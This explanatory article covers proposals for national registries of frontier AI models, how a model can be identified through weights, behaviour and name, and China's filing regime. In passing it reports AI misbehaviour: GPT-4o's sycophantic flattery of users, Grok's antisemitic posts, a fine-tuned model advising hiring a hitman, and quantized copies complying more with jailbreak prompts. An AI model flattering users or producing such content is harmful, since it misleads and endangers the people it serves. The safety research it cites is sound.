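# National registries of frontier AI models and how they identify a model

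## What a model registry is and what counts as a model's identity

An AI model registry is an official database in which a developer must record an AI model, usually before offering it to the public. A typical entry lists the company responsible, the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, and the tests its developer ran. China, the European Union and some US states have rules in force that cover part of this. Proposals for fuller registries focus on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) presented registration as a first step, because the public could not tell who might be responsible for the benefits and risks of generative AI.

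Keeping a list of models is easy, but it is much less clear whether an inspector, a buyer or a court could later use the list to establish that a given model is the one on file. Companies and cars can be matched to their register entries fairly well. AI models are harder to identify because developers change what they offer under the same product name, and because much of what shapes a model's answers lies outside the model.

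### What registration does

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a model registry as a centralised database of frontier models that holds standard commercial and specific safety-relevant information. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the legal side as a requirement that a person, company or product be known to a government agency before it can lawfully take part in a market.

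A licence goes further than a registry because a regulator decides beforehand who may carry on an activity and can turn applicants away. A mandatory safety standard sets rules for how a company carries on the activity, and enforcement may come only after the product is on sale. The registries proposed by McKernon and colleagues and by Hadfield include neither. The developer discloses what it knows about the model and may then proceed. McKernon and colleagues leave both out on purpose because they consider AI safety testing too immature to support a pass mark.

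A public transparency report also differs from a registry, because it is written for the public. Under Hadfield's scheme, disclosures would go only to the government, to make frontier development "legible" to the state.

Older registers serve different purposes. Company registers help people find the responsible party. A company must name an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, so a person with a claim against it can start a lawsuit without having to find its owners. Car registers mainly distinguish one car from another, using a vehicle identification number (VIN) that differs even between cars of the same make, colour and year. Professional registers add a power to withdraw permission, since a doctor or lawyer who breaks the rules of practice can lose the registration and with it the right to work. Hadfield would apply this power to AI. Commercial buyers would have to check that a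 model's registration is valid, so suspending it would work as an "off-switch". This would make registration closer to a licence than the definitions above suggest, because the state could remove a model from the market even though its developer needs no approval to enter.

These registers also define identity differently. A company can replace its staff, products and address and legally remain the same company, because the register records a legal person. A VIN is assigned to a car's physical body and stays with the car when its tyres or owner change. An AI model is a file (or a set of files) that anyone with access can copy exactly, that its developer can replace overnight, and that most users never see.

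### Which models have to register: compute thresholds

A registry needs a rule for which models to include, so that it does not have to list thousands of student projects. In 2024 McKernon and colleagues judged the available capability tests inadequate for setting such a rule and suggested measurable stand-ins: the number of parameters (also called weights, the numbers a model learns in training), the amount of training data, and training compute. Training compute, the most important of these in practice, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before the model exists.

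A compute threshold is a cutoff on this scale. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier developers sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. McKernon and colleagues report the same figure for President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been repealed. Hadfield and her co-authors proposed a threshold just above the largest model of 2023 because the state had no knowledge of models beyond that size. They did not claim that danger began there.

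A threshold determines which models are registered, but it doesn't distinguish between them. One training run can produce many saved versions of a model that all exceed the threshold, and a compressed copy has the same training history as the original.

### How a deployed model is made

A language model is a very large network of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights and its architecture (the plan of the network) determine how it computes. In pre-training, an algorithm uses an enormous body of text to adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint.

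Post-training then turns this raw predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The company first trains the model on example answers written by people or by existing models. It then has the model write answers, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Each update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT involved new post-training and so produced new weights. OpenAI made five major updates between May 2024 and May 2025, all under the same name.

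A version is a checkpoint that a developer treats as distinct and names, and a model family is a group of related versions. The number of versions depends on who names them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts three dated versions of GPT-4o, with a default that may change from one to the next, but five updates to the model inside ChatGPT.

The deployment configuration, set after training, is everything besides the trained weights that shapes a service's output, including the number format. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but many copies are quantized, meaning that each weight is rounded to 4 bits. It can then take only sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. The quantized copy is usually almost as capable, but it can differ in what it refuses to do. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More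 Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get round a model's refusals, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied in 45.0% of cases and its 4-bit copy in 34.8%. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply. Its 4-bit copy continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, against 18.0% for the original.

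Ordinary quality checks can miss such changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format and found nine in which text quality held steady or rose while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Both studies used small models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to frontier models. The rounding method also matters. Kaya found one popular 4-bit format that shifted neither Llama nor Qwen.

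Another part of the configuration is the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. On 7 July 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, restored some outdated instructions, including one to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The company traced the behaviour to particular lines through experiments. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model. If that is right, the weights did not change during the episode, though outsiders have only xAI's account to rely on.

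Operators also add filters, which are separate programs that block certain requests or answers, and connect the model to tools such as web search or a program that runs code. The model together with its software, instructions, filters and tools is an AI system. Tools and settings can greatly change a model's test scores. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for the same weights under different settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model solved 50.4% of the problems at low reasoning effort without tools, 72.9% at low effort with tools, and 97.9% at high effort with tools. A single test score for this model in a registry would mean little without the settings.

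The last influence is the infrastructure that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. With open-weight models, many companies can host the same file. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, drew attention to a benchmark in which gpt-oss-120b gave surprisingly different results at different hosts. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Amazon's service trailed the leading host by 6.3 percentage points, according to Durner's blog post *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*. The post also notes higher scores in later reports, so the gap may have come from early faults in setting up the model.

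Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, conclude that customers use a "service object", defined by the model variant, provider, technical interface, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. They work for a company that monitors providers and routes traffic between them, so they have a commercial stake in providers being different. Their data also concern price, speed and compatibility more than the quality of the answers. Still, including time in the definition seems right, given the GPT-4o and Grok cases.

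Some services choose the model only when a request arrives. A request may use an alias, a name that points to whichever version is current, or may go to a fallback model when the usual one is overloaded. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving tools in April 2026. Several of them reported part of how a request was routed, such as the service tier or the fallback model, but none gave the customer a portable record of the full route behind an answer.

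### Three senses of "same model"

People who say that two models are the same may mean any of three things.

*Same weights* means the stored numbers are identical. This is the strictest sense of "same model" and the only one with a yes-or-no answer. A 4-bit copy is not the same model in this sense, because rounding changes the numbers.

*Same behaviour* means that two models respond alike, which always requires someone to choose the tests and the tolerance. In Kaya's study, running unchanged weights twice on 100 prompts gave identical text every time for the two models checked. An 8-bit copy, which is rounded much less than a 4-bit one, reproduced the original's reply exactly in only 8%, 35% and 7% of cases for the three models. An automatic judge also changed its verdict on whether the reply was harmful for between 3% and 10% of prompts. Yet the overall rate of harmful replies did not change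 significantly, so the 8-bit copy counts as the same model if the test compares overall rates, but not if it compares individual replies.

Two models can count as the same because they have the *same product name*, the one that appears on the invoice. This is the easiest sense to check, but it gives the least information about the software. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI offered an endpoint named DeepSeek-V3 that, from March 2025, served the later V3-0324 weights. One set of weights can also go by two names. In August 2026 a model appeared anonymously as "Ox Alpha", and the Chinese company Zhipu AI then confirmed that it was its own GLM-5.3-Flash. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) recounts that outside testers had already matched it to the GLM family, though not to a particular checkpoint.

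The three senses diverged over a few days in April 2025, when GPT-4o's weights and behaviour changed but its name did not. On Friday the 25th, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the effect, which altered the behaviour again but not the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and about a day later users had the old weights back. Someone who wanted to sue over advice received on the Saturday and commissioned a test of GPT-4o the following Wednesday would have tested different weights from those in use when they received the advice.

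Customers also cannot always find out afterwards which version of a model answered. *HarvestBench* (2026) reports that on 15 August 2026, Anthropic's model list gave a dated identifier for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only an undated name for newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5. A response from the service repeated the undated name, so a customer's log would show which model the customer requested but not which weights produced the response. Hadfield sees the same difficulty for regulators, because outside testers of a proprietary model find it hard to know whether the developer modified it after the test.

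The product name is usually enough to identify the responsible company. Telling one version from another requires an identifier tied to the weights, and relying on an old safety test also requires some assurance about the configuration.

### Hashes and commitments

The standard way to identify a computer file is by its cryptographic hash, a short, fixed-length value that a public procedure computes from the file's contents. Anyone who runs the procedure on an identical file gets the same value. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash of a weights file can therefore identify a checkpoint much as a VIN identifies a car, except that every exact copy of the checkpoint has the same hash.

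Any change to a weights file changes its hash, so a 4-bit copy of a model gets a new hash even if its behaviour has barely changed. Nobody can tell from the two hashes that the files are related. According to xAI, the fault in the Grok episode lay in text outside the weights file, so a hash of the weights would have stayed the same throughout. Checking a hash also requires access to the file, which users of a hosted service do not have.

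A commitment lets a developer put a fact on record now and reveal it later. The developer computes a value, such as a hash, from private data like a weights file or system prompt, and publishes only that value. Nobody can read the data from it. In a dispute, the developer gives the data to the inspector or court, which repeats the computation and checks whether the result matches. A hash alone is enough for a large secret file. For something short and guessable, such as a test score, the developer first mixes in a long random number, since otherwise an outsider could hash every plausible score and compare the results with the published value. A match proves that the data have not changed since publication, but not that they were accurate when published or that the company's servers were running the model they describe.

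## Proposals for mandatory registration of frontier models

The best-developed proposals for a national registry of frontier models were written because governments did not know who was building the most powerful models, or what those companies knew about them. The proposals do not use hashes or commitments. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, helped write all three of the main texts. Hadfield and colleagues published the first in July 2023 as a short commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, followed in September 2024 with a design of about sixty pages, and Hadfield restated the legal case in 2026 in the scientific journal *PNAS*. According to her biography in the 2023 commentary, she had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. This is relevant to the proposals' claim that the burden on developers would be light.

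### The legibility argument

Hadfield takes the word "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who used it for a state's ability to see what it governs. Early states mapped land and imposed surnames (in China from the fourth century BCE) so that officials could tell who owed tax on what. Modern states register companies, pesticides and securities for similar reasons. AI companies register as businesses, so they are legible in this sense, but their models are not.

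Before late 2022 this hardly mattered. A bank might use a narrow program to score loan applicants, but the bank already had a regulator. Hadfield thinks large language models changed this. They are general-purpose, so rules for particular uses do not cover the underlying model, whereas governments regulate electricity as well as the appliances that run on it. Nobody can tell how a trained network will behave by inspecting it. Her example is a model that researchers fine-tuned on insecure computer code, which then also advised people unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. Outsiders cannot easily do the research needed to predict such behaviour. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but few organisations can afford to build a frontier model, and the companies that build them keep their methods secret.

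Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI poses an existential risk, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the worry is ridiculous. One modest argument for registration is that a government has no good way to choose between these views, but it can collect the evidence that companies already hold.

This seems right as an argument for collecting information, but if developers cannot predict what their models will do, their disclosures contain only the results of the tests they happened to run. An office that reads every developer's disclosures would probably gain more by comparing them, since it could notice that one company had found a dangerous capability the others had never looked for. A rough description of each model is enough for that, and it matters little whether the description fits one checkpoint or its successor. Exact identity starts to matter when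 the government uses the registry to control what people may buy.

### Confidential disclosure and the duty on buyers

Hadfield and colleagues wanted developers to describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, for instance in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The developer would keep the weights and training data. A developer whose filing was inadequate or deceptive would, at a minimum, lose its registration.

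The 2023 commentary also proposes a more unusual duty on customers, which would make it unlawful for individuals as well as companies to use an unregistered model. Hadfield compares this to the rules that penalise employers who fail to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country, and banks that fail to check that a business is registered. The duty would relieve the state of much of the enforcement work. It would also affect foreign developers that have customers in the country but may have no office there.

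The duty has narrowed over time. McKernon and colleagues would still allow small fines on individuals, but they expect the rule to work mainly between businesses, by covering companies that build a model into phones, search engines or software. Hadfield's 2026 version covers only commercial purchasers. McKernon and colleagues would make one small part of the registry public, so that anyone could search for a model and check whether its developer had registered it. Each registered model would be listed under an identifier assigned by the registry, and its developer would receive a digital certificate and a logo to display.

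A buyer who does not find a model in the registry cannot tell whether it is being sold illegally or falls below the registration threshold, because the registry keeps the figures that decide this confidential. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts with large clients that a model is registered or does not have to be. That would probably work for a phone maker with a legal department, but a small firm that downloads a free model may have nobody to give it such a guarantee.

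### Suspension as an off-switch

Under the 2023 commentary's proposal, a model would lose its registration as a penalty for bad disclosure. The off-switch Hadfield later proposed could also stop a model that turns out to be dangerous even though its developer has broken no rule.

A suspension would affect buyers only when they checked the registry. If they checked only when signing a contract, existing customers could keep using a suspended model for months. Hadfield therefore suggests that buyers might verify status continuously, potentially at each API call (each request a customer's software sends to the model), but she leaves the engineering open. In the simplest design, the customer's software would look up the model's registration number before every request and stop if the model was listed as suspended. The registry would then have to run at all times, since an outage would force every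 customer either to halt or to carry on unchecked. Alternatively, the registry could sign a certificate that expires after, say, an hour and refuse to renew it for a suspended model. This design would tolerate short outages, but suspensions would take effect after a short delay.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and transactions on their own. Each operator would run a "runtime supervisor", a program that relays interactions with another party's agent only if that agent presents a valid registration. The registry would be independent of every operator, so the government would not have to rely on vendors' statements about their own agents.

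These checks look up the status of a name or number, so if a developer registers one checkpoint and answers requests with another, the lookup still comes back valid.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two models offline, without having a registry. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June, days after Anthropic launched them, because a partner company had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic complied by suspending access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and both models went offline worldwide, including on partner platforms such as Amazon's. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that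 some trusted US organisations got Mythos 5 back two weeks later and that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export-control law directly on AI models. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had suggested in 2023 that export-control law might support a first version of the registry.

An order naming two products was enough here because one company controlled access to both. A registry would not let a government act much faster against models like these, but it would help it act against foreign developers, whom it can reach only through buyers in its own country. Export controls restrict foreign users, whereas suspending a model's registration would restrict users at home.

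Neither denying access nor suspending registration works well on open-weight models. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that once others have copies, there is no single point at which to deny access. Suspension could make it unlawful for a business to use its copy, but the copy would still run. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own internal processes should have to check its registration.

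She also says little about who may suspend a model, and the only ground she gives is the appearance of "significant enough risks". A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would limit the power to suspend models far more tightly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A registry with the power to suspend models would need some rule of this kind, because a suspension could disable thousands of businesses that depend on the model.

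### What developers would file

McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public release. They accept that a model can do harm before then, for instance if developers lose control of it during testing or someone steals the weights, but they think earlier registration would demand much more of developers and regulators and produce less reliable information.

| Subject | What the developer files |
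|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration or tax number, legal form, address, emergency contact |
| Names | Trade name of the model family, a unique name for each version submitted, market status, release date |
| Openness | Licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters (accurate to within 10%) and the average number active in use |
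| Compute | Operations used in training, retraining and post-training (within 10%) |
| Training data | Number of tokens (within 5%) and types of data, but not their source or copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, notable innovations |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider, but not the location of data centres |
| Security | Measures protecting the weights, data and source code |
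| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests the developer chose to run, including successful attacks on safeguards |
| Use and monitoring | A plain description of what the model does, and what the developer watches for after release |

Tokens are the units, often words or parts of words, into which developers divide training text. The list does not include a hash of the weights or any other value computed from them. It also omits the system prompt, safety filters and other deployment settings.

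An entry of this kind describes a model but does not identify it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the earlier version it restored a few days later presumably had the same architecture and number of parameters, and their training compute was almost certainly within 10% of each other. The two versions would match on most of the technical fields in the table and differ in name and release date, both of which the developer supplies. Test results might also differ, but the developer chooses the tests. McKernon and colleagues want the architecture described well enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones with different performance. This would help distinguish models of different design, but not two checkpoints of the same design.

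The proposed registry certificate has the same weakness. McKernon and colleagues compare it to the certificates behind the padlock in a web browser, which tie a site's name to a cryptographic key. The site must prove in each new secure session that it holds the matching private key. The registry certificate would tie a registration to a model's name without a similar check of what the server is running, so a company could display a genuine certificate beside an unregistered model.

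A developer could add a hash with little effort, since computing one takes minutes even for a very large file. An inspector or buyer who has the file could then determine whether it is the registered one. The omission also affects another of the report's aims, which is that one country's registry should be able to recognise a registration made in another. Without a common identifier, two registries would have to guess from names and approximate sizes whether their entries concern the same model.

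### The thresholds against a 2026 model

A model would have to be registered if it met any one of four conditions, which McKernon and colleagues offer as an example and set just above the models of early 2024:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if developers trained the model mainly on data about a high-risk field or someone has shown that it lowers the barrier to entry there (the fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and self-replication or self-improvement)

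The third condition counts active parameters because many models are now sparse, meaning that they send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which about 49 billion are active for any one token. Its total just exceeds 10^12, but its active parameters are only a twentieth of the number needed to meet the condition.

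It would probably escape the compute condition too. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. McKernon and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-405B had the largest known training set in 2024, at about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. With that much data, a model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold. Even with 10^14 tokens, which would trigger registration by itself, it would need only 2.9 × 10^25. Post-training adds to these figures, and the proposal counts it, but it would have to use several times as much compute as pre-training to make up the difference.

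For a dense model, in which every parameter is active, the parameter and compute thresholds nearly coincide. With 10^12 parameters and Llama's training set, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the compute threshold. The two thresholds do not match for sparse models, which may never reach 10^12 active parameters.

The remaining condition is the one for high-risk fields. A model like Mistral Large 4 would easily exceed 10^23 FLOP, so its registration would depend on whether someone had shown that it makes, for example, cyberattacks easier for beginners. McKernon and colleagues doubt the available tests and do not recommend prescribing any particular one. A developer could therefore have to register a model because it tested carefully, while a careless competitor avoids registration.

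The compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight or nine months. That is roughly three halvings from September 2024 to December 2026, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 10^25 at the end. They say the criteria will need continual revision, and these estimates suggest that a figure written into a statute in 2024 would already need it.

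Hadfield says that open-weight models do not currently count as frontier models because they are considerably smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so this comparison relies on outside estimates. The generalisation was shaky even in 2024, when the model with the largest known training set was open-weight. Open-weight models now exceed a trillion total parameters, so size alone is a poor reason to expect them to stay outside the registry. Hadfield allows for this, saying that the threshold should move and that smaller models may turn out to need regulation.

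### Objections

Cuéllar, one of the originators of the registration idea, also co-wrote a detailed critique that supports the complaint that registration would be a burden. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing may weigh most heavily on organisations with few resources and strengthen a handful of rich companies, and many such concerns also apply to registration. McKernon and colleagues reply that developers would mostly report what they already know, that they would update entries twice a year, whereas a US government proposal called for quarterly reports, and that only a few laboratories build frontier models. The reply is convincing for those laboratories, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations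 can also afford to file reports. It is less convincing for the high-risk threshold, which is a thousand times lower and could cover academic biology groups, and for small buyers who must check what they use.

Companies also fear that a registry would expose their trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues propose keeping its contents confidential and, more effectively, limiting what it collects. It would not ask for the location of data centres or for an architecture description detailed enough to copy, so it could not leak them. The researchers acknowledge that the US government has failed to protect sensitive data, citing the theft of 22.1 million records from the Office of Personnel Management in 2015. Yet they ask for test results that include successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which they count among the information that would help malicious actors. Their proposal therefore protects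 trade secrets reasonably well but leaves the government holding a collection of known weaknesses. A hash would be one of the least sensitive items on file.

Some critics see registration as a first step towards licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they also list licensing schemes, mandatory off-switches and restricted access among the measures a registry could make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important foundation where the public wants licensing. The denial therefore fails if it means that registration and licensing are unconnected. In McKernon and colleagues' defence, a registry by itself demands far less than a real licensing scheme. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, the state would authorise only developers who submit to oversight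 to train potentially risky systems, and could make access to the newest chips depend on it. In June 2026, Commerce required a licence to export two models, and then withdrew the requirement, with no registry in place, which also counts against the idea that registration is what leads to licensing.

Model identification matters most to the objection that registration would be hard to enforce. Developers have reasons to avoid registering, and McKernon and colleagues propose to fine them a share of annual turnover, with the duty on buyers as the main incentive. This looks strong against a developer that never registers, because its business customers would also be breaking the law. It is weaker against a developer that registers one model and then serves another. Volkswagen, one of their precedents for large fines, installed software to cheat emissions tests in cars that were properly registered,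 so no buyer could have found the fault by looking them up. A model registry would face the same kind of evasion, and the proposal gives officials no stated power to inspect a running service and no identifier to compare it with. McKernon and colleagues want compute figures to fall within 10% of an independent assessment, but they do not say who would carry it out or with what access.

### Registers that governments have adopted

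Governments have so far adopted parts of the idea. New York City, Amsterdam and Helsinki keep registers of the algorithms their administrations use, and Britain has one for public bodies. The US Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. New York State, however, has opened a portal where large frontier developers must register themselves by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

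Chinese officials verify and audit submissions to the country's algorithm register before a covered service can enter the market, so registration there already works partly as a licence. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, counts 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the Chinese one by November 2025.

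## China's algorithm filing and generative AI filing

China has three procedures for officially recording AI. The oldest, *algorithm filing*, covers the programs behind recommendation feeds, search rankings and synthetic media. *Service filing* is for companies that offer the public a generative AI service such as a chatbot, and officials test the service before launch. *Application registration* is for companies whose products run on a model that has already been filed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, oversees all three, partly through provincial offices.

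The rules apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that for generative AI this generally means any product open to the public. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers about the process between April and June 2024. The definition does not depend on training compute, so a small model on a phone needs a filing, but a developer could apparently train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and use it in-house without one.

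### Algorithm filing

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of the country's AI rules by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists five kinds of algorithm that they cover: generating content, personalising feeds, ranking, searching and filtering, and scheduling. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended the filing duty to providers of synthetic text, voices, music, images and virtual people, and to the "technical supporters" that supply the technology. Bit Wise gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE model, which has two entries because Baidu filed it once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as a technical supporter, for products it sells to businesses.

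Article 24 of the 2022 rules gives a company ten working days from the start of a service to file. The steps appear in the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city. A company enters its own details in the CAC's online system and waits for officials to approve them. It then describes the algorithm and names the products that use it. It also submits four documents:

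- a signed undertaking
- an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety
- a safety self-assessment
- the text it proposes to publish

Filing results in a number, which companies covered by the deep-synthesis rules must show prominently on their website or app, with a link to the published entry.

The published entries contain very little. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the first thirty, which the CAC released in August 2022. Most were one page long, with six short answers. The social media platform Weibo described the algorithm behind its trending searches as a sum of popularity in search, discussion and sharing, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du thought an outsider could more or less have guessed this. They concluded from screenshots in the system's user manual that the regulator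 receives more than it publishes. Companies must name each dataset they trained on and its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the self-assessment, but they do not appear to hand over code.

Weibo could rewrite or retrain its algorithm many times without making that description false, so the public entry does not distinguish one version from another. It is also unclear how closely officials examine a filing before they issue a number. The ten-day rule implies a notification after launch, and Bit Wise's sources called algorithm filing largely a formality. The comparison of the Chinese and British registers, however, describes official checks before a service enters the market. Differences in date or province may explain some of the disagreement, since the lawyers described procedures that kept changing.

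### Filing a generative AI service

Seven government departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and the Measures took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a safety assessment and complete the existing algorithm filing, including its procedures for changing or cancelling an entry. The article only extends the older procedure, but Bit Wise found that the CAC had also set up a separate, much more demanding one, and that a company with a public chatbot typically goes through both. One lawyer explained that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow.

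Guangzhou's guide describes service filing in these steps:

1. The company reports to the provincial office of the CAC and obtains a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises its papers or adjusts the model and submits again.
4. The provincial office sends a successful application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical evaluation.
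5. The CAC issues a filing number and publishes it. A company that fails at the national stage has to file again.

The filing documents include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the company's own test questions. The company also describes its algorithm, training data and content moderation.

Guangzhou also asks for two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation switched on and one with it switched off. Officials can compare the model's output with what a user would see, and so find out whether a service behaves well because of its training or because of a filter, at least at the time of the test. None of the proposals for a frontier registry gives officials this kind of access.

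Bit Wise reports that companies may have to fine-tune a model repeatedly until the CAC is satisfied, so the model that receives a number may differ from the one first submitted. The government publishes only successful filings, and no company formally fails, because a rejected company can adjust its model and try again, though some may repeat this for a long time.

Scholars disagree about whether service filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model's safety. Sheehan's description fits the steps in Guangzhou's guide better, so service filing is in practice a licence. When the CAC announced in July 2026 that it had filed seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's,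 Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) also described this as "regulatory approval".

### The 31 risks and the pass rates

Bit Wise found no official account of what the CAC tests. The best published guide is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Its stated purposes include supporting filing and registration. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and state bodies. The standard sets requirements for service providers but is only a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, so officials may test other things.

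The standard sorts the risks of generated content into 31 categories. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them.

| Group of risks | Categories | Examples | Minimum questions per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 50 |
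| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company can choose where to put the other 870 or so. It must update the bank at least once a month.

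To test the model, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also check answers to at least 1,000 questions with keyword lists and classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories). In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This rate applies to the model's output before any other processing. A model can therefore pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, and the company's filters must handle such answers in the live service. The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

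For a separate test of refusals, a company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model cannot pass by declining to discuss politics at all.

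Training data must also pass two checks. At least 96% of items must be acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 or more, and at least 98% in an automated check of 10% or more of the data.

The 31 categories do not explicitly include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a developer losing control of a model, which are the dangers that led to the proposals for frontier registries. Officials could place some of these under the national security category. But a filing number is mainly evidence that a model's answers met content rules, and is weak evidence about anything else.

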